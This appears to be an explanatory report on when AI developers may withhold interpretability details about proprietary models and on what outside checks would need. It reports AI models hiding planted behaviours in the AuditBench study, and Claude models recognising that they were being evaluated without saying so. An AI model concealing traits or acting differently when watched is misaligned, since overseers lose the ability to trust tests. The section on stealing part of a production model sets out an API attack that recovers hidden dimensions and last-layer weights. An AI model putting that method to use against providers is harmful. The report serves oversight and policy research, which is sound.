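# When may AI developers withhold interpretability details about proprietary models?

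## What would an outsider need in order to check a claim about a closed model's internals?

Interpretability is AI research that tries to explain how a model produces its outputs by studying the numbers inside it. Some of its best-known results come from companies that study their own products. Anthropic, for example, has published collections of concepts it found inside its Claude models and diagrams of how Claude arrives at particular answers. Claude is a closed (proprietary) model, so customers can use it through an app or a programming interface (API) but cannot obtain the files that run it. *OPEN-1B* (2026), the report on a fully public training run, points out that they cannot learn its architecture either.

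A reader who doubts a finding about a closed model's internals usually cannot rerun the experiment. Developers leave out details that a rerun would need. They say these details might reveal the model's design, help people misuse it, give away commercial secrets or cost too much to prepare. How much an omission matters depends on the claim, because different claims need different evidence.

### The numbers inside a model

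A language model turns text into numbers, transforms them many times and converts the result into a prediction of the next *token*, a word or fragment of a word. The *weights* are the learned numbers that determine those transformations. They stay fixed during use, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. *Activations* are the intermediate numbers the model computes from a particular input, so they change with the input.

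The transformations happen in *layers*, one after another. Each layer passes the next a list of numbers for each token. The length of that list, for example 4,000, is the *hidden dimension*, a basic measure of a model's size.

Single entries in the list rarely mean much to a human reader, so researchers look for *features*, which are directions in the space of activations that they take to represent concepts. A direction here is a fixed set of proportions among the 4,000 numbers. The usual hypothesis is that models hold many more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) described a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's products, that becomes active when a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic, it also responds to mentions in Japanese,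 Chinese and Greek.

They found it with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites the activations x at one layer as a sum of a few features out of many:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_F(x)·d_F

Each d is a feature's direction, each f(x) is the strength (zero or more) with which that feature is active on this input, and b is a constant. Training reduces both the squared error of the reconstruction and a penalty that grows with the strengths of the active features. The penalty drives most strengths to zero. The largest autoencoder in the study had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a token. Its reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

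An autoencoder of this kind describes one place in the model and does not show how one feature leads to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues built a *cross-layer transcoder* to show these links (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). Its features each take input from one layer and help reproduce the computation of that layer and all later ones. Substituting these features for the corresponding parts of the original model gives a "replacement model" made of pieces that people can label. The researchers use it to draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. The number on each arrow is the strength of the first feature multiplied by the strength of its connection to the second.

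The standard example is the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced through Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The model also used a more direct shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin".

The replacement model only approximates the original. For a small 18-layer research model, the best transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained matched the original's most likely next token in half of the test cases. A graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by altering features in that model and observing the effects.

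### What a customer can see

Ordinary users of a closed model send text and get text back, and some APIs also return the probabilities of the output tokens. Evaluators call access to outputs alone *black-box*. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines *grey-box* access as adding some internals, such as certain activations or output probabilities, and *white-box* access as full access to the system, including the ability to train it further.

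In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no closed model whose provider supplies internal states. They concluded that researchers can use a closed model to prove that some behaviour can occur, but not to study mechanisms. Even the outputs are unreliable evidence about the model itself, because providers update and retire versions, and the text a customer receives comes from a larger system that may use hidden instructions, filters or web search.

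In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) sorted 66 safety papers by the kind of model access they used. None of the 25 papers on interpretability relied on an API alone. Fourteen studied models that the researchers or their organisation had built, nine studied open-source models and two mixed several kinds of access.

### Four kinds of claim

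The simplest claim is that a feature for some concept exists, meaning that the concept is present when the feature is active and vice versa. Templeton and colleagues tested the first condition by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well roughly 1,000 activating passages fit the features' labels, on a scale from 0 to 3. Passages with strong activations fit very well. The researchers state that they picked the four features in this test for their straightforward meanings.

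Weak activations are harder to check than strong ones. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post by an outside reader, objects that most of the time the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Outsiders can debate this because Anthropic published randomly sampled activations along with the strongest ones, but they still have to trust that the samples are what the model produced. A full check would require the autoencoder, the labelling method and the model's activations on text the checker chooses. It would also require a baseline, because automatic labels can score well even on random structure, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) warns. The checker would also want to know how many features the researchers looked at before choosing the ones they showed.

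A stronger claim is that changing the feature changes behaviour. When Anthropic turned the bridge feature up, Claude's replies began to focus on the bridge. Checking such a claim requires altering activations while the model runs, which Bucknall and Trager treat as a separate permission from reading them. A researcher can learn something by switching a component off without seeing its values. If a developer put the altered model online, visitors could confirm that it talks about bridges, but they could not rule out a hidden instruction as the cause. The checker also needs the prompts, the size of the change, the failed attempts and a comparison, such as an equally large change in a random direction.

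Joshi and colleagues use refusal of harmful requests to illustrate how far a result reaches. If activations at one layer predict refusal, a researcher may say that refusal is readable from that layer. If editing those activations produces refusal, the researcher may say that the edit works under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the finding will hold up against a new kind of attack.

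Researchers may also claim that a circuit, a set of features acting on one another, explains an answer. In the Dallas case, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features, and the original model answered "Sacramento". A customer can confirm only that the unaltered model answers "Austin". To check the circuit, an outsider needs the transcoder, the full graph and a record of the choices made in simplifying the graph. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained, and people then group the remaining features by hand. The layer at which the researchers intervened also matters, because with their technique some effects before that layer agree with the graph by construction.

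Methodological choices can change the conclusion. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right and that their methods were too different to compare. An outsider also needs to know how many prompts the researchers tried. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that their published examples are successes.

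Studying open models can partly make up for the lack of access to closed ones. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) used a public transcoder and interface to produce graphs for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. *ADAG* (2026) reports that separate analyses of the Dallas prompt found very similar two-step circuits in Claude Haiku and in Meta's open Llama 3.1 8B. That is good evidence for the method and makes the finding about Claude more plausible, but it is not a check of Claude itself.

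The last claim is that a white-box test found no sign of a bad trait, such as a hidden objective. *White-box evidence* comes from a model's weights or activations, and there is a strong case for wanting it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model concealing a trait can produce the same test outputs as a model without it. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) cite an experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data found a planted objective, while a team with only API access did not.

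A negative result is strong evidence only if the test reliably detects the trait when it is present. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to confess it. They then told an AI investigator to identify the planted behaviour and allowed it ten guesses per run. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used only the models' outputs, and sparse autoencoders added little. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger model may well do better.

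Without a test's catch rate, an outsider cannot calculate how much a negative result lowers the chance that a model has a trait. Suppose that chance is 10% beforehand and the test never raises a false alarm. If the test catches the trait 58% of the time, a negative result lowers the chance to (0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90), or about 4.5%. If it catches the trait only 35.5% of the time, the chance falls to about 6.7%. Even a measured catch rate may mislead, since *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of explanations of model behaviour, notes that results on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones.

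A developer's report that merely cites internal evidence doesn't help much either. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model write 60 audit reports on policy passages, using internal evidence from the wrong case. Reviewers gave 39 of the reports at least 4 out of 5 for both correctness and misuse of evidence. The passages were enough to make the reports sound right, so a reader needs the evidence itself to notice the problem.

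| Claim | What a full check needs | What product access supplies |
|---|---|---|
| A feature for a concept exists | Autoencoder and labelling method; activations on text the checker chooses; random baseline; number of features examined | Nothing about the feature |
| Changing it changes behaviour | The feature's direction; ability to alter activations; prompts, strengths and comparisons; failed attempts | Unaltered behaviour |
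| A circuit explains an answer | Prompt, transcoder and graph; pruning and grouping choices; ability to alter the original model; number of prompts tried | The answer |
| A white-box test found no sign of a bad trait | Test code and thresholds; activations; exact model version; catch rate on models known to have the trait; number of tests run | Outputs, which may look the same with or without the trait |

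An outsider with the weights could compute every activation in the table and make every alteration. An outsider without them could do most of the same checks through an interface that runs their prompts and lets them read and change activations, provided they trust that the interface uses the real model. Nobody can work out from the weights how many prompts the developer tried, so that denominator has to come from the developer's own records.

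### Withheld from whom, and how visibly

A developer can leave information out of a publication and still share it with someone outside the company. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces through which evaluators could use some grey-box and white-box tools without direct access to the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists "clean rooms", isolated environments for analysing sensitive material. Such arrangements let outsiders check a claim, but only if the developer admits them. If the developer withholds the information from everyone, outsiders can only take its word. A safety claim may be true and still be what Seth and Sankarapu call *fragile*, meaning that no independent party can reproducibly check it or that the evidence does not justify inferring it.

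It also matters whether readers can see that something was withheld. A *marked redaction* shows where a passage is missing and why, for example with a black bar and the note "removed: reveals model size". An *unmarked omission* gives no sign that anything is missing. If a developer prints ten successful graphs without saying how many it made, readers cannot tell whether ten out of ten succeeded or ten out of four hundred, and they may not think to ask. If the gap is marked, they can at least discount the claim or press for the missing number.

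### When withholding is legitimate

From here on, withholding an item counts as legitimate if it meets all four of these conditions.

1. The reason is true of that particular item. A fear of exposing the architecture might apply to the hidden dimension and have no bearing on a list of prompts.
2. The harm avoided outweighs the checking lost. The same missing item can cost little under one claim and everything under another.
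3. No less restrictive way would do. The developer might round a number, delay it, show it to a confidential reviewer or open part of the model. When Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on four language models, access to a single hidden layer brought most of the benefit of looking inside.
4. The claim is no stronger than what the developer has shown.

A developer can meet the fourth condition by claiming less, without releasing anything. The claim "We found a two-step path on this prompt" needs far less support than "the model reasons in steps". Lindsey and colleagues limit their claims in this way, presenting their case studies as existence proofs and adding that they cannot guarantee similar mechanisms elsewhere.

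## What have developers left out, and what reasons did they give?

Anthropic gave its clearest explanation of what it withholds in its May 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues describe the model as proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons" and write that some of their publication decisions reflect this. They name three such decisions: not reporting the model's size, leaving the units off certain plots, and using a simplified *tokenizer* (the program that splits text into tokens). For more on the safety reasons, they refer readers to Anthropic's 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, where the company explains that it generally does not publish research aimed at improving AI across all kinds of tasks, because it does not want to speed up progress in capabilities.

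The statement gives two reasons and three items without linking each item to a reason. A reader cannot tell whether Anthropic kept the model's size secret because competitors could use the number or because publishing it might be dangerous. The list also begins with "such as", so it may be incomplete. The policy in the essay is about a kind of research, and Templeton and colleagues do not explain how it would cover a model's size or tokenizer.

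Anthropic also did not release the autoencoders, an omission that isn't on the list but matters more for checking than any of the three that are. This is an inference, but Anthropic probably withheld them because the number of entries in each autoencoder direction equals the model's hidden dimension, so anyone with the files could learn that number.

### What the Sonnet paper does contain

Templeton and colleagues identify the model as version 3.0 of Claude 3 Sonnet, released on 4 March 2024, in the fine-tuned form that customers were using. Besides the autoencoder with about 34 million features, they trained two smaller ones with about 1 million and 4 million. All three explained at least 65% of the variance.

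"Scaling Monosemanticity" also reports how many features were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, although this makes its largest autoencoder look less impressive. About 2% of the features were dead in the smallest autoencoder, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. Only about 12 million of the largest autoencoder's 34 million features were therefore active in the sample. Without this disclosure, readers would have thought it had nearly three times as many working features as it did.

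The paper also gives much of the training method, including the training objective and the strength of the penalty on active features. Before training, the researchers rescaled the activations so that their average squared length equalled the hidden dimension, which the paper writes as D without giving its value. They describe the layer they studied as halfway through the model but don't give its number. Someone applying the method to another model doesn't need either number, because they would use that model's own hidden dimension and middle layer. The numbers also wouldn't help anyone rerun the experiment on Sonnet without access to the model itself.

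The missing units are a different matter. The statement does not identify the plots, but those showing computing power are likely candidates (an inference). Templeton and colleagues found that the autoencoder's training loss L falls roughly as a power of the computing power C:

L ≈ a·C^(−b)

Measuring C in an undisclosed unit changes a but not b. As long as the axis keeps its scale, readers can still see how quickly extra computing power helps, but not how much a given result takes. Both a competitor and an auditor planning a replication would want to know that amount.

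Simplified tokens probably blur which fragment of a word a feature responded to. That hardly affects a claim about the Golden Gate Bridge, but it could affect a claim about spelling or rhyme. Anthropic disclosed more about tokens a year later, when Ameisen and colleagues wrote that the tokenizer of their 18-layer research model has a special "Caps Lock" token, so the model produces the acronym "DAG" as "dag". Readers needed this detail to follow the example. The researchers did not state whether Claude's tokenizer works the same way.

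### GPT-4: a viewer for the closed model, files for the open one

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) appeared about two weeks after the Sonnet study and announced an autoencoder with 16 million features. OpenAI released code and a full set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, an open model from 2019. For GPT-4, it released a website that shows passages that activate each feature. Visitors can judge whether a label fits those passages, but they cannot submit a new sentence to see whether it activates the feature.

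Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, supply the technical details. They trained the GPT-4 autoencoder on 40 billion tokens, and only 7% of its features were dead. They also fitted a formula for its error, given n features of which k may be active at once:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k·ln k + β_n·ln n + γ·ln k·ln n) + exp(ζ + η·ln k)

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" gives all six constants in its formula for the reconstruction error of autoencoders trained on GPT-4's activations: α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. With 16 million features and 32 active, the formula gives an error of about 0.30, or 30% of the error from always guessing the average activation. Outsiders can check whether the same formula fits an open model, but they would need GPT-4's activations to test the GPT-4 constants.

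The researchers often used a fraction where an exact figure would have described GPT-4. They say the autoencoder reads a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 but don't give the layer's number, though for GPT-2 small they give both the fraction and the number, 8. To measure what the autoencoder misses, they replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The patched model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Using a percentage let them report this damaging result without revealing how much computing power GPT-4 took.

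The same autoencoder scores a more favorable 98.2% on a common measure that compares the reconstruction with the effect of setting the activations to zero. Gao and colleagues argue that this measure overrates poor autoencoders, because zeroing a whole layer does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. They put the 98.2% in a footnote, since publishing only that figure would have been accurate but misleading.

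OpenAI's announcement gave no reason for withholding the GPT-4 autoencoder and did not point out the omission, so readers have to notice it themselves. OpenAI released autoencoders for the open model but not for the closed one, so the reason is probably its general secrecy about GPT-4's design, though this is an inference.

Gao and colleagues partly make up for the missing details by stating that every result they present either looked qualitatively similar on GPT-2 small and GPT-4 or came from only one of the two model families. A reader who reproduces a result on GPT-2 therefore has some reason to expect it on GPT-4, but must trust OpenAI's statement that the results were similar.

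### Claude 3.5 Haiku: symbols, proxies and proportions

Anthropic published its circuit-tracing work in March 2025 as a methods paper and a set of case studies on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the methods paper, Ameisen and colleagues explain how to build and train a cross-layer transcoder, give pseudocode for the pruning procedure and share the code for the interface in which readers can explore the graphs. They do not list the transcoders or the 18-layer research model among the things they share.

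Ameisen and colleagues do not give Haiku's number of layers or its hidden dimension, and their instructions use symbols for both. They label sample features from the research model by layer number (1, 5, 9, 13 and 17), but label Haiku's "First layer", "Mid-layer" and "Final layer". They do not mention or explain the difference. Anthropic had declined a year earlier to reveal the size of Sonnet, so the same policy is the obvious explanation, but this is an inference.

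They treat computing requirements similarly. The largest Haiku transcoder had 30 million features and trained on about 16 billion tokens, but the paper does not report how much computing power this took. Instead, it gives estimates for Google's open Gemma 2 models. A transcoder with 2 million features for the version with 2 billion parameters (individual weights) would need about 210 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI. One with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would need about 3,844 hours. The researchers present these estimates as a rough guide for others, who would find them more useful than a figure for Haiku because they can run Gemma themselves. There may be a second motive, though this too is an inference. Combined with the published numbers of features and tokens, a figure for Haiku would help readers estimate the model's size.

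The greater difficulty in judging the Haiku findings is that much of the quantitative testing was done on the smaller, 18-layer model. To see how faithfully its replacement model imitates the original, the researchers disturbed both in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions, but the discrepancies grew considerably from layer to layer. Haiku's transcoder is a looser fit, with a reconstruction error of 21.7% against 11.5% for the smaller model's, so the 0.8 figure may not hold for Haiku.

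The tests may have used the smaller research model because it is cheaper to work with, rather than for secrecy. In at least one place, the researchers used Haiku instead, to explain how a model adds 36 and 59, because the patterns were clearer there. They provided the research model's graph for comparison.

Lindsey and colleagues say a good deal in their case studies about how they made their choices. They report signs of planned rhymes in about half of the poems they investigated but give no count, as with their success rate for prompts. They also say they labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of altering them. The order matters because researchers who already know the effects can group features to match. Only Anthropic's internal records could confirm that Lindsey and colleagues worked in this order.

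One omission in the circuit-tracing work comes close to a marked redaction. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the public interface is a simplified version of their internal one, list the analysis tools they removed, and suggest that others may want to rebuild them. They say they simplified the interface to make it easier to share. The passage makes clear that the public tool is incomplete. A similar sentence about the transcoders would have taken little space.

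### Newer tools and the same boundary

Researchers at Anthropic have since developed a method that describes activations in ordinary language (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). They train two language models together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The researchers used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which, on their reading, Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

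The researchers released the training code and trained pairs for popular open models, but not a pair for Claude. The reason is easy to infer. Both members of a pair start as copies of the model under study, so releasing the pair for Opus 4.6 would mean releasing two altered copies of Opus 4.6. Outsiders can use the open versions to find out how often the method invents things, but they cannot find out whether it did so in the Opus audit. The researchers corroborated the audit findings with independent techniques, but they also did that work inside Anthropic.

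Google DeepMind has also openly released Gemma Scope, a large collection of autoencoders for its open Gemma models.

### White-box results in system cards

A developer publishes a *system card* with a model to report the model's tests and risks. White-box findings in a card carry more weight than those in a research paper, because they are part of the developer's public case that the model is fit for release.

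In 2026 Anthropic included a white-box section in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected organisations. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the methods, the company trained an autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The autoencoder's features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The summary describes the model studied as a snapshot from post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. This is less precise than Templeton and colleagues' description of Sonnet. If the snapshot differed from the finished model, findings about one might not hold for the other.

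The news report *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as undisclosed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that their successors are a single underlying model with different safeguards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the successors' system card, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences between the card's training summary and earlier ones. The same four details therefore probably remain undisclosed for the newer models, although this is an inference from two outside accounts.

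Some of the card's white-box results are quite specific. Anthropic had an AI investigator use interpretability tools to examine transcripts of its behavioural tests, and a judge model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. One of the scores was for *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence linked this recognition to something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

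*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites these figures and credits the company with a serious effort to measure the problem. However, it argues that confusing wording and incomplete results make even the 43% hard to interpret, and that the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Both the direction and the size of that change matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tests. If awareness makes no difference, 1% is a fair estimate for situations in which the model does not suspect a test. If awareness suppresses all misbehaviour in 43% of the tests, the misbehaviour all occurs in the other 57%, at a rate of about 1.75%.

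Anthropic may never have made the estimate, as the critique's title suggests, so it would be wrong to record this gap as something the company withheld. Readers cannot tell from the card whether the estimate was made, but a sentence such as "we did not measure this" would settle the question.

Some other headline results in the cards depend on resources that outsiders lack. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists internal testing frameworks, proprietary evaluation methods, large computing budgets and configurations that the public API does not offer. It describes such practices as common among leading developers, and credits Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google do about comparisons between models and about test questions that leaked into the training data.

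Anthropic treats omissions more openly in its risk reports, which argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It published its August *Risk Report* (2026) in redacted form, with a section on the scope and transparency of the redactions. The table of contents refers to one system only as "Model 2", so readers at least learn that a second model exists and that Anthropic is not naming it.

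| Publication | Withheld or missing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet features, May 2024 | Model size, units on certain plots, full tokenizer | Stated: "safety and competitive reasons", not matched to items |
| | Autoencoders, hidden dimension | Not stated for these items; inferred: the same reasons |
| GPT-4 features, June 2024 | GPT-4 autoencoder | None in the announcement; inferred: general secrecy about GPT-4 |
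| Circuit-tracing methods, March 2025 | Haiku's layer count and hidden dimension, its transcoder, the cost of training it | None; inferred: secrecy about the model's size |
| | Some tools in the graph interface | Stated: a simpler version is easier to share |
| Natural language autoencoders, May 2026 | Trained pairs for Claude models | Inferred: they are altered copies of Claude |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 system card, November 2026 | Effect of evaluation awareness on behaviour | Unknown; Anthropic may not have measured it |
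| | Parameter count, architecture, training data and methods (inferred from accounts of earlier cards) | Inferred: commercial secrecy |

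## Could interpretability details reveal a model's architecture or weights?

Secrecy about a model's size is the most likely explanation for most of the omissions that developers did not explain. That reason holds only if the missing details would reveal the size and outsiders have no easier way to find it. Details could also reveal the model's architecture, which includes its dimensions and how its parts fit together, or its weights. Anyone who obtains the weights has the model itself and can remove its safeguards.

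### What ordinary interfaces gave away

In 2024 the hidden dimension of several closed models turned out to be measurable through the public API, with no help from interpretability research. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, exploited the last step of a language model's computation. At that step the model multiplies its final activation vector g, which has d entries (d being the hidden dimension), by a matrix of weights W. The result is a list z with one score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary:

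z = W·g

GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so each response is a list of about 100,000 scores. A model's hidden dimension, d, is typically a few thousand, and every list is a weighted sum of the same d columns of the output matrix W. The lists therefore all lie in a d-dimensional subspace, much as every point on a flat sheet of paper lies in one plane of a three-dimensional room.

The attacker sends more than d random prompts and stacks the responses in a table. A *singular value decomposition*, which splits the table into independent directions and orders them by strength, then shows how many directions the responses use. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, the strengths dropped sharply at almost exactly that number. The estimate was off by at most one for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the attack returned 757 instead of 768 because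 the model barely uses the other 11 dimensions.

The same decomposition also yields W, up to an unknown d × d matrix. Outputs alone cannot fully resolve this ambiguity, because rotating all the model's internal vectors and rotating W to compensate would leave every output unchanged.

Real APIs didn't return all 100,000 scores. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a bonus B to the scores of tokens they chose. A large enough bonus pushes any token i into the top five, next to a reference token R. The returned log-probabilities y then give the difference between the two original scores:

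z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

Each query handles four tokens, so the attacker works through the vocabulary four tokens at a time.

Recovering the hidden dimension of OpenAI's small model ada (1,024) cost about $1 in queries, and recovering its whole last layer cost about $4. For babbage (2,048), the costs were $2 and $12. Recovering the hidden dimension of one version of gpt-3.5-turbo cost $200, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that recovering its last layer would cost about $2,000. OpenAI confirmed that the recovered hidden dimensions were correct.

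At OpenAI's request, the researchers did not print the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo. They marked the redaction with an asterisk and a note explaining the reason. They also chose not to extract that model's last layer, and they deleted the data they had collected on OpenAI's models. Readers lost very little, since they could test the method on open models and see the published results for ada and babbage, which OpenAI had already retired.

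OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. Carlini and colleagues calculated that the attack becomes about ten times as expensive if customers cannot combine token bonuses with log-probabilities. Bonuses alone still leak scores, because an attacker can search for the smallest bonus that makes a token the model's first choice. The best such attack needed 3.7 queries per score, compared with a quarter of a query for the original method. How much an API reveals therefore depends on its settings. An API that returns only text and accepts no bonuses blocks all these attacks, although the researchers warn that other settings, such as unrestricted control over sampling randomness, might also leak scores.

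Adding noise to the scores protects the last layer better than it protects the hidden dimension. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, tested this on a toy model with 64 dimensions. Even when the noise was as large as the scores, the attack still found the correct dimension, but the error in the recovered last-layer matrix grew in proportion to the noise. A provider who wants to hide the dimension might do better to fake it. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide by padding its last layer with extra directions that carried only noise.

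Before the changes, the attack applied to several models, including GPT-4. Anyone who ran it then may already know GPT-4's hidden dimension, so withholding the GPT-4 autoencoder in June 2024 could hide that number only from people who had not measured it.

The last layer is also a small part of a model. In Meta's open model LLaMA 65B, which has 8,192 dimensions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it holds about 262 million of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layers below it. Khilar argues that the outputs do not contain enough information to do so. In a toy example where the inputs used only 8 of the 64 dimensions, Khilar could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in an inner matrix without affecting any output. Real text uses much more of a real model, so that proportion is a poor guide to GPT or Claude, but weights that no input uses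 cannot be recovered from any model's outputs.

Copying a model's behaviour is easier than recovering its parts. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) lists recovering weights and architecture among the most technically challenging attacks. In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, Liu and Moitra (2024) prove that a learner can closely imitate any model in a simplified class by querying it, without needing its weights. The number of queries grows only as a polynomial in the length of the text, the size of the vocabulary and the *rank*, which measures how much the model has to remember about the text so far. The theorem does not cover real models in general, but customers can also train imitations on a real model's answers. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether weight-stealing attacks add to that danger.

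### What one feature vector gives away

Releasing even one complete feature vector reveals d, because anyone can count its entries. In Templeton and colleagues' formulas for the Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders, each feature has two such vectors, one for detecting the feature and one for writing it back.

Publishing the Golden Gate Bridge vector would have revealed Sonnet's hidden dimension, which equals the number of entries in the vector. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* had to guess that number when judging whether 34 million features was unusually many for a model like Sonnet. It guessed about 12,000 if Sonnet resembled GPT-3, or about 8,200 if it was closer to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. These guesses give about 2,800 and 4,100 features per dimension, while the author's own team mostly used two per dimension. Either guess supports the conclusion that Anthropic used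 a great many features, so the missing number mattered little here.

Developers can avoid revealing d, the model's hidden dimension, if they publish only the angles between a small set of features, which show which concepts the model treats as similar. A table of the cosines between n features has at most d independent directions, so once n exceeds d, the decomposition that Carlini and colleagues applied to output scores would reveal d here too. This is an inference from the mathematics, and it suggests that angles between a few hundred features are fairly safe to publish but angles between 20,000 are not.

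The missing units on the Sonnet plots may protect the same number. An autoencoder with F features has about 2·F·d weights. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so the total computing power C for T tokens is:

C ≈ 12·T·F·d

A reader who could find C, T and F for one training run could calculate d by division. Templeton and colleagues plotted the best number of features and of training steps against computing power, which comes close to supplying all three values. They did not say that they left the units off for this reason, so that explanation is an inference.

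### From width and depth to size

The hidden dimension alone does not determine how many weights a model has. An outsider also needs L, the number of layers. In a standard *dense* model, one that uses all its weights on every token, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The attention part contains four matrices of d × d weights. The feed-forward part usually contains two matrices of d × 4d. That makes 4d² + 8d², or 12d², per layer:

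weights ≈ 12·L·d²

For d = 8,192 and L = 80, the formula gives about 64 billion.

The formula can be far off, as a test on Google's open Gemma 2 models shows. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024) lists the models' dimensions and true parameter counts. The last column excludes the table that turns tokens into vectors, because the formula doesn't cover it.

| Model | d | L | 12·L·d² | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
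| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 26 | 1.7 billion | 2.0 billion |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 42 | 6.5 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4,608 | 46 | 11.7 billion | 26.0 billion |

The formula underestimates the largest model's size by more than half. That model's feed-forward part is twice as wide, relative to its hidden dimension, as those of the other two models, and neither d nor L reflects this.

The rule fails for *mixture-of-experts* models. Each layer of these models contains many feed-forward parts, called experts, and the model sends each token through only a few of them. The number of experts does not affect the length of the activation vector. Suppose the 80-layer model above had 16 experts per layer and used two for each token. It would then have 4d² + 16 × 8d² weights per layer, or about 709 billion in total, and would use about 107 billion of them for any one token. Someone who knew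 only d and L could not tell this model from the one with 64 billion. Developers rarely disclose whether a closed model uses experts, so for many of today's models d and L would give a rough minimum for the number of weights.

Publishing features with their layer numbers reveals, exactly or approximately, how many layers the model has. Giving a layer's position as a fraction of the model's depth reveals much less. For example, Gao and colleagues located their GPT-4 autoencoder five-sixths of the way through the model, which, if exact, suggests only that the number of layers is a multiple of six.

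Attribution graphs can also reveal a model's depth, or number of layers. In the graphs of the 18-layer research model, a node's height on the page corresponds to its layer. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues instead placed each node according to the longest path to it from the input. They also merged the *error nodes*, which represent what the transcoder fails to reproduce at each layer, into one per token, so a reader can't count them to find the number of layers. The researchers gave no reason for either change, and both also make a crowded diagram easier to read. The graphs still reveal a minimum depth, because an arrow from one feature to another always leads to a later layer. A chain of 15 features therefore means that the model has at least 15 layers.

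### What a training bill would reveal

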